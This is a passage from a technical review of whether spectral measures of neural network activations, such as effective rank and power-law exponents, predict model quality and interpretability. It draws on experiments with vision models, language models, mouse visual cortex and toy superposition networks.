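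These results are impressive for a statistic that uses no labels, but the design of the experiments favoured it. Some of the settings push a network towards or away from collapse, so collapse was a common reason for a network to do badly. Even so, the network with the highest rank did not always perform best. On a dataset of car models, the best VICReg network had a lower rank than some of the networks it was compared with. Garrido and colleagues concluded that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

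Agrawal and colleagues gave a simple reason why no spectrum can guarantee a good representation. Suppose the activation vectors of a good representation are shuffled among the images, so that a picture of a dog gets the vector that belonged to a truck. The set of points is unchanged, and so is every singular value, but a linear readout can no longer distinguish dogs from other images.

### Wider tests on vision models

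*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 pretrained vision models on six datasets. Most of the models were trained with supervision, and the team measured RankMe on the final layer because public releases rarely include the projector. Across all models, the rank correlation between RankMe and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. Within each of four architecture families, the correlation was much higher, often above 0.8, and it was statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset.

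Model size may explain part of that agreement. Larger models in a family tend to have wider layers, which allow a higher RankMe, and they tend to be more accurate for other reasons. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by layer width, the correlation was significantly positive in only one of the 24 combinations and significantly negative in eight. Dividing by width probably overcorrects, because effective rank usually grows more slowly than width, which lowers the ratio for wide models. Still, the test gives little evidence that the better models in a family use a larger share of their available dimensions.

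The results for α were worse. Its correlation with accuracy was close to zero on most datasets, and the estimate of α depended heavily on which part of the spectrum the line was fitted to. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of scenes, accuracy fell as α approached 1 from below, whereas it should have risen if α = 1 were ideal.

The stable rank did better on the 32 self-supervised models, where it correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, while RankMe did so on only two. Intrinsic dimension was the best predictor overall, with lower values predicting higher accuracy. A representation can have a low intrinsic dimension and a spread spectrum, so this result doesn't contradict the case for linear spread, but it does mean that "more dimensions are better" is wrong as a general rule, even in vision.

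These comparisons are all between different models. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) asked whether RankMe would reveal that a single network was getting worse during training. Kakati generated images from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, and trained small networks on them with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. At each checkpoint, Kakati used linear readouts to try to recover the three numbers from the activations.

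In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readouts improved, then abruptly got worse and did not return to their peak. The networks had lost one combination of the three numbers, while others stayed easy to read. The training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. In a closer check of 13 declining runs, RankMe was higher at the end than before the decline in all 13, and in 11 after centring. The checkpoint with the highest RankMe always came after the decline had begun. Choosing it typically lowered R², the share of variance that the readouts could predict, by 0.21, which was no better than taking the final checkpoint.

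The images were artificial and the networks were small. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, showed no decline on the same data. The information that the readouts failed to recover may still exist in a form they couldn't use. But the original argument was about linear readouts, and here they got worse as the spectrum spread out. The spread came from directions that carried little of what Kakati was measuring.

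### Expansion and compression in language models

Rank measures were designed to detect collapse, a characteristic failure of self-supervised vision models. Language models train on a different task, next-token prediction, and their spectra do not simply widen as they improve.

Li and colleagues followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through pretraining. At each checkpoint they ran about 15,000 passages of web text and computed the covariance effective rank and α from the vectors of the last tokens. The training loss fell almost steadily, while the spectrum went through three phases:

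- **Warm-up.** While the learning rate was still rising, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. The models' output at this stage was repetitive and took little account of context.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew two- to threefold and α fell.
- **Compression.** Later the effective rank fell and α rose, as variance became concentrated along the leading directions again.

To see what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the matching run was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases, so agreement with the lookup model mainly reflects memorised short phrases. Agreement rose during expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on multiple-choice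 science questions improved in both phases. Li and colleagues take TriviaQA to require information from a longer context. Accuracy on it stayed low for most of the expansion and then rose sharply, mostly during compression.

The warm-up phase fits the view well, since the most collapsed models were also the least capable. The compression phase does not fit, because the models learned to answer trivia questions just when the view predicts they should have been getting worse. One could reply that the expansion had to come first, and that compression then organised what the model had already stored. The data are compatible with that, but anyone who makes this reply has to give up the claim that a higher rank means a better model.

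Li and colleagues proposed an explanation for the sequence using a small mathematical model, a linear network that sorts inputs into more classes than it has dimensions, with some classes much more common than others. Gradient descent separates the common classes first, and the representation expands as the network grows more confident about them. The rare classes come later, when no unused dimensions are left. Directions with large singular values grow fastest, so the network encodes most of the new information along directions that are already strong, and the effective rank falls. Compression disappeared when the classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for all of them. Language meets both conditions for compression, because some words are far more common than others and vocabularies are much larger than the width of a layer. In this account, compression is a sign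 that the network has begun to learn rare cases, although real transformers are not linear.

Li and colleagues also tracked Tülu 3.1, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, raised the effective rank. Direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, also raised the effective rank. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, lowered the effective rank.

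On a set of competition mathematics problems, the reinforcement-trained model, which had the lower rank, solved more than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Lower rank thus went with more reliable answers and less variety, which gives some support to the idea that spread reflects a wider range of behaviour. However, in a separate experiment with a smaller OLMo model, later pretraining checkpoints had a higher effective rank but, after fine-tuning on one set of conversations, did worse on a different set. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and the amount of training changed along with the spectrum in every comparison.

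### Damage that raises the rank

Wang tested the view more directly by damaging a language model on purpose. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on instructions and responses in four ways, with three random seeds each. The first was ordinary training. The second used only one type of question, the third multiplied the learning rate by 15 and skipped the usual gradual start, and the fourth cycled through the same eight examples. Wang then measured the final layer and the prediction loss on about 31,000 tokens of held-out text.

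| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
| One type of question | 2.59 | 816 | 179 |
| Excessive learning rate | 3.15 | lower by 3.6 standard deviations | 183 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |

The model trained on eight examples was by far the worst, with a loss 75% higher than after ordinary training, yet it had the most spread-out activations in all three seeds. Anyone judging model health by rank would have picked it as the best of the twelve runs. The excessive learning rate lowered centred RankMe, as the usual reading predicts. It also raised effective rank slightly, but the rise was within the variation between seeds.

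The rank rose because a larger share of the variance moved into the tail. During training on the repeated examples, the top eigenvalue fell from 85 to 75 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the top direction's share dropped from 13% to 9%. Wang does not know why this kind of overfitting scatters the activations. Training on only eight examples is also an extreme case, and the result comes from a single small model. But one counterexample shows that a rising rank can't be assumed to mean improvement.

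A natural fix is to watch for both rises and falls. Wang tried this by training three healthy models for 300 steps, then splitting each into four branches. One continued normally, two received the damaging treatments described above, and one switched to mathematics problems at a high learning rate. An automatic detector checked five statistics every 10 steps for sustained changes in either direction. For each model, Wang set the detector's thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two.

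The detector raised an alarm within 60 steps in all nine damaged branches. The direction of change in centred RankMe also helped to identify the cause, since RankMe rose with repeated examples and fell first in the other two treatments. A monitor that checked only for falling RankMe would have missed the repeated examples for the full 600 steps.

As an early warning, however, the spectral alarm added almost nothing to the held-out loss. Wang also set a threshold on that loss, and the alarm came before the loss crossed it in only one of the nine branches, by a single 10-step interval. The spectral detector also gave false alarms in all three healthy branches, while the loss threshold gave none. This weakens much of the original reason for using rank measures on language models. Checking accuracy in vision requires labels, but any held-out text already contains the next tokens needed to compute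 the loss.

The branches that switched to mathematics got worse on the original instructions, with the loss rising from 2.58 to 2.98, but improved on new mathematics problems, with the loss falling from 1.40 to 1.10. The spectrum changed because the model was learning mathematics, and whether that counts as damage depends only on the choice of test.

### Where rank remains informative

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) supports the link between rank and quality. It studies a method that trains a network to predict the vector of a hidden part of the input, using squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the plausible answers. A hidden patch of an image usually has one likely appearance, so the average is sensible, but a missing word may have many unrelated candidates, and their average may represent none of them. The network can then reduce its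 loss by giving all the candidates similar vectors, which erases the differences between them.

Dinh and Vo found this pattern when they trained a text network on 100,000 sentences. Its effective rank degenerated, its vectors became more alike, and it did poorly on other tasks, while a comparable image network kept a healthy rank. The problem recurred with five different samples of sentences. A falling rank is informative here because the training objective rewards merging inputs, which is the situation the argument about lost distinctions describes.

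Jha and Reagen make a broader case in *NerVE*. They measured the feed-forward layers of small language models just before and after each layer's nonlinear activation function. Before it, most of the variance lay in a few directions. After it, the spectrum was flatter and the participation ratio higher, so the function had put variance back into barely used directions. GELU, a smooth activation function, eventually produced a higher participation ratio than the simpler ReLU, and the model that used GELU also predicted text better. Flatter spectra also tended to accompany better predictions across other design changes, such as constraints on the weights. But these comparisons are between differently built models, so a design change could have flattened the spectrum and improved predictions independently. The measurements also come from the wide layers inside each block, whose spectra may differ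 from those of the residual stream that Li and colleagues and Wang measured.

Only a narrower version of this view is justified. Severe collapse is a good reason to suspect that a layer has lost distinctions, provided that the low measurement isn't caused by a few enormous activations, which a later section covers. Comparing ranks is most useful between runs of one training method that is prone to collapse. When there is no severe collapse, extra spread may come from useful features, memorised phrases or scattered noise, and we can't distinguish these from the singular values alone.

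Even where rank predicts accuracy, people may not be able to understand the representation. A linear readout can be accurate by combining hundreds of directions that mean nothing individually, as long as some weighted sum of them gives the right output. None of these experiments tested whether a person could name what any direction stood for.

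## The view that concentration marks an orderly and readable representation

To understand a layer, a person has to examine its directions one at a time, and a concentrated spectrum leaves fewer to examine. If five directions hold 95% of the variance, someone can sort the inputs along each one, compare the two ends and try to name the difference. This is hardly practical with 700 directions. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) makes a similar argument for principal component analysis (PCA), which computes the principal directions and their variances. PCA gives people a few axes to inspect, compare with known concepts and follow through training, if the leading directions contain much more signal than noise.

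*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a case that fits this view. Each token in the experiment combined several parts. Before training, the principal directions of the token embeddings had no visible structure. After 500,000 steps, the effective rank was lower, and different pairs of principal directions grouped the tokens by different parts. The top 12 singular vectors contained nearly all of this structure. The late compression phase in language models, covered in the previous section, could be a similar change toward a more orderly representation.

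Another argument for concentration is based on redundancy. Suppose 100 neurons all carry the same signal, each with its own independent noise. Their average keeps the signal but has only a hundredth of the noise variance, and losing one neuron hardly changes it. If signal and noise are equally strong in each neuron, one direction out of 100 holds just over half the total variance. Redundancy therefore both concentrates the spectrum and makes the signal easy to read. The drawback is that all 100 neurons are used to represent a single signal.

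### The 1/i spectrum in the mouse visual cortex

The best-known account of this trade-off comes from neuroscience. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice viewing 2,800 photographs. A neuron's response to the same image varies, and this noise has its own spectrum. To exclude the noise, they showed each photograph twice and used cross-validated PCA, which counts only variance that recurs in both showings.

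The variance along the i-th principal direction fell roughly as 1/i, a power law with α = 1. Photographs also have power-law spectra, but the pattern persisted after Stringer and colleagues removed the correlations between pixels.

They also proved that smoothness limits how slowly the eigenvalues can decay. If the stimuli vary along d dimensions and the response is a continuous and differentiable function of the stimulus, then in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the i-th eigenvalue must fall faster than i^(−(1+2/d)).

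The case d = 1 shows where this exponent comes from. Let the stimulus be an angle θ, and write the response as a sum of waves, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on, each along its own direction. A wave with k cycles is k times as steep as a one-cycle wave of the same amplitude, so if its variance is λ_k, it adds about k²λ_k to the average squared slope of the response. With λ_k = k^(−α), the total is the sum of k^(2−α), which is finite only if α is greater than 3, the value of 1 + 2/d when d = 1.

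With d dimensions there are about k^d waves of up to k cycles, so the i-th wave has about i^(1/d) cycles and adds i^(2/d−α) to the sum, which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. The bound is 2 for two-dimensional stimuli, 1.2 for ten dimensions and 1.02 for a hundred. Natural images vary in so many ways that their bound is close to 1. Stringer and colleagues also showed the mice stimuli with fewer dimensions, and α rose as the theorem predicts.

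They concluded that the mouse cortex spreads its activity about as widely as smoothness allows. A flatter spectrum could carry more information, but fine details would dominate the response, and a tiny change in the image could alter it completely. This is an argument against extreme spread, but it gives little support to strong concentration. A 1/i spectrum with 1,000 dimensions needs 688 directions to reach 95% of the variance (see the earlier table of statistics), which is far too many to inspect.

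Also, the theorem shows only that a smooth code must have a fast-decaying spectrum, not that a code with such a spectrum must be smooth. Shuffling the responses among the images, as in the previous section, can destroy a code's smoothness without changing its spectrum.

### Later estimates of the exponent

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argued that cross-validated PCA is biased. Noise tilts the estimated directions away from those where the signal varies most, so the method can underestimate the leading eigenvalues. They developed an estimator that avoids this bias and applied it to the original seven recordings. No single power law fitted the eigenvalues, because the exponent was about 0.5 over the first ten directions and about 1.2 after that. Cross-validated PCA had given an average exponent of 1.01.

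This makes the code higher-dimensional by one statistic and lower-dimensional by another. The participation ratio was 1.68 times as high as a 1/i spectrum would give, because the first ten directions have similar variances. But the first 357 directions accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for the 1/i spectrum. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) applied a nonlinear estimator to the same data and found an intrinsic dimension of about 150, close to the participation ratio. So the activity does not appear to lie on a simple curved surface that PCA missed.

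The best support from the brain for the concentration view comes from the first ten directions, which held about 30% of the variance. Their signal-to-noise ratio was on average 7.7 times that of a single neuron, as expected from the redundancy argument. In the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), both classical models of vision and deep networks predicted the leading directions over 25% better than they predicted single neurons. However, in the 2024 analysis, classical models often explained less than a quarter of the variance of the first and strongest direction, while they explained up to half for some other leading directions.

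Other studies report a range of exponents. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong et al., 2022) reports a value near 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports about 1.6 from brain scans and argues that keeping only the leading directions would lose information about the images. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) points out that an exponent below 1, measured in the mouse hippocampus, appears to violate the smoothness bound. These studies differ in brain area and method, so the variation may not all be biological, but α = 1 is clearly not a general constant of brains.

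### Robustness when the spectrum is imposed

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can train them towards a chosen spectrum. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues from the tenth onwards towards a 1/i decay, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. They then tested the networks on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors.

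In a network with one hidden layer, the penalty made the classifier much more robust to adversarial images, although it had seen none in training. The penalty also made the spectrum less concentrated than the ordinary network's, spreading the activity over more directions. But when Nassar and colleagues forced the middle layer of a deeper network to have a completely flat spectrum, the network became fragile, and in fully connected networks a 1/i spectrum in the last layer did not restore robustness. These results suggest that networks are more robust with an intermediate spectrum than with a highly concentrated or flat one.

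### From redundancy to interpretability

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, extended these ideas from robustness to interpretability. To explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, they treated each layer as a communication channel with limited capacity. A network that used the whole capacity would need a very dense code, which they argued would be hard to interpret.

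To support this, they described a network that receives a prime p, a base g and a number x, and outputs the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. The calculation is easy, but cryptographers believe that recovering x from the answer is infeasible for well-chosen primes. If they are right, no efficient method could find x from the activations of a layer that held only the answer, so some dense codes are unreadable. The example doesn't show how readable the codes of ordinary networks are, since few tasks resemble encryption.

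Noise pushes networks the other way, toward redundancy. Dropout, a common source of noise, switches off a random fraction D of a layer's neurons at each training step. Without redundancy, every dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the remaining information, so (1 − D)^N of it survives N layers. A code with error correction can preserve a fraction 1 − D through all of them. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, 11% of the information survives without redundancy, and up to 80% survives with error correction.

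Marshall and Kirchner expected a redundant code to have a steep spectrum and a dense code a flat one. They report α as the slope of the spectrum on a log–log plot, so their values are negative, and their −1.5 corresponds to α = 1.5 in the convention used here. For a layer of width m, they estimate the capacity as

C_α ≈ C − |α| m log(m/e)

where C is the capacity of the densest code. In their derivation, the i-th direction has a range smaller than the first by a factor of i^|α|, so it loses |α| log i bits. Adding up log i from 1 to m gives log m!, which is approximately m log(m/e). For 1,000 neurons and |α| = 1, the loss is about 8.5 bits per neuron. The formula probably overstates the loss by a factor of two, because it treats the variance as the range, and the range is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The qualitative conclusion still holds: with the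 largest variance fixed, a steeper spectrum leaves less room for information.

### The autoencoder experiments

They tested the theory on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, built from the standard image network ResNet-18. (In the main text, they report training it on ImageNet without dropout, but in the methods section they report using the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset and a dropout rate of 20%.) They found that α was slightly above 1 in the early layers, fell below 1 in the middle and rose well above 1 at the end. They concluded that the middle layers use a denser code than the early and late ones.

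These values come from a line fitted only to components 10 to 50. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and λᵢ = 1/i, those components hold 22% of the variance, while the first nine hold 38%. The estimate of α therefore leaves out the directions a person would inspect first. Marshall and Kirchner also note that the spectra of later layers deviate substantially from a power law.

The fitting range can affect the estimated exponent even when the true exponent is known. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) that a random layer with a polynomial activation function preserves the exponent of its input, apart from a logarithmic correction. Yet when they started with an exponent of 1.31 and fitted a line to components 11 to 200 of the output, they got values between 1.06 and 1.17. A fitted value close to 1 is therefore weak evidence of whether the true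 exponent is above or below 1.

A power law can also appear without the network having learned it. In an untrained ResNet-20, Paquette and colleagues found exponents between 1.13 and 1.34, compared with 1.35 for the CIFAR-10 images. Training made the last layer slightly steeper, with an exponent of 1.40. Marshall and Kirchner acknowledge that the exponent in the early layers they studied matches that of natural images.

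### Random projections and the critical exponent

To measure how easy a layer is to read, they showed the autoencoder a dot moving in a circle and projected each frame's activations onto three random directions, which produced a curve in three-dimensional space. They measured the curve's roughness by its "action", half the squared speed added up over time. Curves from the early layers jumped around, while some later layers gave smooth curves that followed the dot. The change occurred roughly where α rose above 1.

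Their explanation is that the average action is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. The sum of i^(−α) over all positive integers i converges if α is greater than 1 and diverges otherwise, so they describe the action as unbounded when the spectrum decays slowly. But a real layer has finite width, so its sum is finite. The table shows the sum for three exponents when the largest eigenvalue is 1.

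| Width of layer | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 50.1 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 102.6 | 12.1 | 3.8 |

The sum can be unbounded only as the layer gets wider, which is the change shown down each column. At any fixed width, the sum changes gradually with α, with no abrupt change at α = 1.

More seriously, the derivation replaces the squared speed of the curve with its squared distance from the origin, which measures size rather than smoothness. Shuffling the frames would make the curve jump without changing the eigenvalues, so no formula based on the eigenvalues alone can give the action. The threshold doesn't follow from the mouse theorem either. The dot's position on its circle is a one-dimensional stimulus, for which the theorem's bound is 3. That bound also applies to the spectrum of responses to the dot, whereas the reported exponents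 were measured with photographs. The curves do become smoother in later layers, but the theory doesn't explain why.

The dropout experiment is stronger evidence because Marshall and Kirchner varied the amount of noise themselves, training autoencoders with dropout rates of up to 80%. Higher rates generally produced steeper spectra and smoother projections, and the random projections explained more of the variance in the input. In the middle and later layers, the spectrum began to look like a step, with a group of strong directions followed by a sharp drop, as they expected from an error-correcting code. Noise in training seems to produce a redundant code that is easier to read linearly.

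However, people can read a code linearly without understanding it. Marshall and Kirchner recognise that dropout makes single neurons harder to interpret, because it encourages the network to spread each piece of information over many neurons. A smooth projection may also combine several properties that all vary smoothly. Marshall and Kirchner also tried random projections on the language model GPT-2 XL, and a later section covers the results.

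A concentrated spectrum can hide simple features. Suppose a layer represents two independent features of equal variance by unit vectors whose inner product is 0.8. The covariance matrix then has eigenvalues in the ratio 1.8 to 0.2, so one direction holds 90% of the variance, the same share as in the toy layer. That direction lies halfway between the two feature vectors, and projecting onto it gives a multiple of the features' sum. Projecting onto the second direction gives a multiple of their difference. Inspecting only the first direction would therefore reveal a mixture, even though each feature has a clear meaning.

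Tests on real networks also suggest that principal directions are not especially readable. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions in an early layer of an image network by the visual similarity of the five images that activated each one most. Directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than single neurons and principal directions. For language models, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour.

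### A network trained on nuclear data

In favourable cases, researchers have nevertheless learned a great deal from a few principal directions. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The data covered 3,363 nuclei. Physicists already have a good approximate formula for one of these properties, the binding energy that holds a nucleus together, so the team could compare what the network had learned with known physics.

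They first checked how many directions the network needed. At a chosen layer, they kept the first k principal components of the activations, set the rest to zero and passed the result through the remaining layers. A small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy. Larger networks can need many more. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on the final layer of image classifiers. Keeping 95% of the original performance required 131 of 2,048 components for ResNet-50 and 109 of 192 for a small vision transformer.

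The nuclear network's embeddings of the proton numbers formed a helix when plotted along their first three components, with the numbers in order along its axis. Stretching the helix shifted all the predicted energies by a constant, an effect similar to that of the formula's main term, which grows with the size of the nucleus. Widening the helix made the predicted energy fall more steeply with distance from the most stable combinations of protons and neutrons.

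Kitouni and colleagues then compared the components of the last hidden layer with terms from nuclear theory:

- The first component matched the main term of the formula.
- The fifth had a staircase pattern that the formula lacks. It resembled a correction from shell theory, which explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable.
- The seventh matched the pairing term, which depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are odd or even.

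### Oscillations that are not in the data

A helix found with PCA may also be an artifact, because PCA can produce smooth waves from data that contain no oscillation. This happens when rows that are close together in some order, such as time, are similar. The entries of the Gram matrix XXᵀ are then large near the diagonal and shrink smoothly away from it, and the eigenvectors of such matrices tend to look like sine and cosine waves. These eigenvectors are the columns of U, which give the coordinates of the inputs along the principal directions, so a plot of the leading components shows regular curves.

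A long random walk in a very high-dimensional space, where each step goes in a new random direction, is an extreme example of a concentrated spectrum with little structure to interpret. After centring, the walk's first principal component is close to half a cosine wave over time and holds about 61% of the variance. The second is close to a full wave and holds about 15%. The plotted curve is smooth, but the walk's only interpretable structure is that each point is near the last.

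Kitouni and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking their patterns were real. One was that a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy, which meaningless components would not do. This shows that the components contain information the network uses, but not that the waves in them are meaningful. If the embeddings merely changed smoothly with proton number, the leading components could preserve most of the accuracy and still show spurious waves.

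Their other reason is more convincing. Spurious waves have a different frequency in each component and are ordered from slowest to fastest, with the slowest holding the most variance. The nuclear network did not follow this order. Its third component separated odd proton numbers from even ones. This is the fastest alternation possible in a list of whole numbers, so it should have come last if it were spurious. Nuclei with odd and even proton numbers also differ physically.

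Two further results support the helix itself. First, it appeared only when the network learned to predict binding energy. Networks trained on several other properties also put the numbers at least partly in order, so if ordering alone produced the helix, it should have appeared in those networks too. Second, changing the helix's dimensions altered the predictions in physically sensible ways, which is evidence about how the network computes as well as how the plot looks.

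The case was unusually favourable to PCA because the input was just two whole numbers and the choice of property to predict, and decades of theory had provided candidate meanings for each component. The team searched by eye for matches between many components and many physical terms, so some resemblances could be accidental. They also did not compare networks with more and less concentrated spectra, so the readable structure may come more from the simplicity of the problem than from the concentration.

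## The view that spectral shape cannot reveal interpretability

Kitouni and colleagues found the helix in their nuclear network by plotting principal directions and comparing them with known physics. From the singular values alone, they could have learned only that a few directions held most of the variance. The argument that this limitation applies to all spectral measures rests more on algebra than on experiments. One can construct layers that have the same spectrum but differ greatly in how easily a person could understand them. Any formula that uses only the spectrum must give these layers the same score, so it cannot define or guarantee interpretability. Spectra and interpretability might still be correlated in the networks that people actually train, but only experiments can show whether they are.

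### Rotation scrambles neurons but not the spectrum

Suppose every neuron in a layer represents exactly one feature. As the first section showed, multiplying the activation matrix X by an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the cloud of activations without changing the singular values. The same holds after centring, since the mean rotates with the activations. The participation ratio, the power-law exponent and the other spectral statistics therefore don't change either.

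However, rotation can completely change what each neuron responds to. For example, if one neuron responds only to curves and a second only to dog snouts, their activations might be (2, 0) for an image of a curve and (0, 1) for an image of a snout. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0.71). The singular values are still 2 and 1, but both neurons now respond to both features. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a random rotation would typically turn every neuron into a mixture of all 1,000 features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022) lists rotation as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons, because it mixes features even when their directions are perpendicular.

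The residual stream could produce the scrambled copy, for the reason given in the first section. A layer that ends in ReLU could not, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the copy in the example contains −0.71. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the activation function makes its axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. When they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a toy network, many neurons came to represent single features, but more of them represented mixtures as the features became sparser. So the readability of neurons depends partly on the activation function and the sparsity of the features, and the spectrum doesn't determine either one.

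The usual reply is that features are directions, and it doesn't matter whether those directions line up with neurons. If the weighted sum Xw reads out a feature from the original layer, then (XQ)(Qᵀw) = Xw reads out the same feature from the copy. By this standard the two layers are equally interpretable, and their spectra should match. The reply also applies to features that occupy several dimensions. Anthropic pointed out that if such a feature behaves linearly, each point on it, such as Tuesday in a circle of weekdays, still corresponds to a direction with a fixed meaning.

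This is a good reply for the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. But anyone who makes it concedes that a spectrum is not evidence about neurons. They still have to find the interpretable directions, which the singular values don't locate.

The reply creates another difficulty, because the same algebra works for any invertible matrix A, since (XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw. If X has full column rank, choosing A = VΣ⁻¹ gives XA = U, whose singular values are all 1. A layer with a very concentrated spectrum and one with a flat spectrum can therefore contain exactly the same linearly readable features, although weak directions may take longer to learn or be more vulnerable to noise. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a reason to take such transformations seriously. It presents a theorem that a broad class of networks trained to recognise objects recovers the true variables behind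 the data only up to a linear transformation. If so, the spectrum depends on both the variables and the transformation that training happened to produce.

### Three features or a hundred

The spectrum also fails to reveal how many features a layer represents. Take a layer with two coordinates and n features, exactly one of which is active at a time, each equally often. Let feature k produce the activation vector

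W_k = (cos θ_k, sin θ_k), where θ_k = 2πk/n

These vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. For n of at least 3 they average to zero, so the covariance matrix is the average of W_kW_kᵀ. Its entries are:

- top left: the average of cos²θ_k, which is 1/2 plus half the average of cos 2θ_k
- bottom right: the average of sin²θ_k, which is 1/2 minus half the average of cos 2θ_k
- off the diagonal: the average of cos θ_k sin θ_k, which is half the average of sin 2θ_k

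For n ≥ 3, the doubled angles are also evenly spaced around the circle, so their sines and cosines average to zero and the covariance matrix is half the identity. This fails for n = 1 and n = 2, where all the doubled angles coincide.

Three features and a hundred features give the same two equal eigenvalues. So does a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1/2 in each direction, which has no distinct features. In each case, all the counts in the earlier table of statistics, from the stable rank to the rank, equal 2.

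The argument also holds when the spectrum isn't flat. Multiplying all the points by a 2 × 2 matrix A stretches the polygon and changes the covariance matrix to ½AAᵀ for every n. With a suitable A, three features, a hundred features, or a stretched Gaussian cloud can match any two-dimensional spectrum.

A layer with d coordinates has at most d non-zero singular values, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d. Larger layers therefore leave even more room for features to outnumber singular values. An effective dimension is at best a lower limit on the number of features, and noise can make even that limit unreliable.

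### Tied singular values

One could respond by using the singular vectors as well as the singular values. This runs into the problem of ties, which the first section mentioned briefly. Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. Let U₂ be the matrix with columns u₁ and u₂, and V₂ the matrix with columns v₁ and v₂. Together they contribute σU₂V₂ᵀ to X. For any 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix R,

σU₂V₂ᵀ = σU₂RRᵀV₂ᵀ = σ(U₂R)(V₂R)ᵀ

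The columns of U₂R and V₂R are again perpendicular unit vectors, so they are just as valid as the original ones. If a layer represents curves and snouts along perpendicular directions, with equal variance and no correlation, PCA cannot pick out the two features. It may return the features themselves, their sum and difference, or any other perpendicular pair in that plane.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause almost as much trouble. Let two perpendicular directions have variances a and b, with a greater than b, and let noise add a small covariance ε between them. The principal directions then rotate by an angle φ, where

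tan 2φ = 2ε/(a − b)

With ε = 0.01, the noise rotates the directions by about 1 degree when the variances are 1 and 0.5, and by 22.5 degrees when they are 1 and 0.98.

Neighbouring eigenvalues are often this close. Suppose someone estimates a covariance matrix with the earlier spectrum, λᵢ = 1/i, from 10,000 independent, roughly Gaussian inputs. The sampling error in the covariance between two neighbouring directions is typically about 1% of their variance. The formula then gives a rotation of 22.5 degrees at about the 50th direction, and more after that. Most of the hundreds of directions a person would have to inspect would therefore be blends of their neighbours.

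Directions with tied singular values can still span a stable space together if a clear gap separates those values from the rest. A researcher can then study what the whole group represents, but shouldn't expect the individual axes to mean anything.

### Superposition in toy models

The polygon would be a mere curiosity if networks never stored more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built the toy networks described in the first section to find out when they do. The input is a list f of feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector x and then tries to rebuild it:

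x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the vector for feature i, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the squared difference between f and f̂, with a higher weight on more important features.

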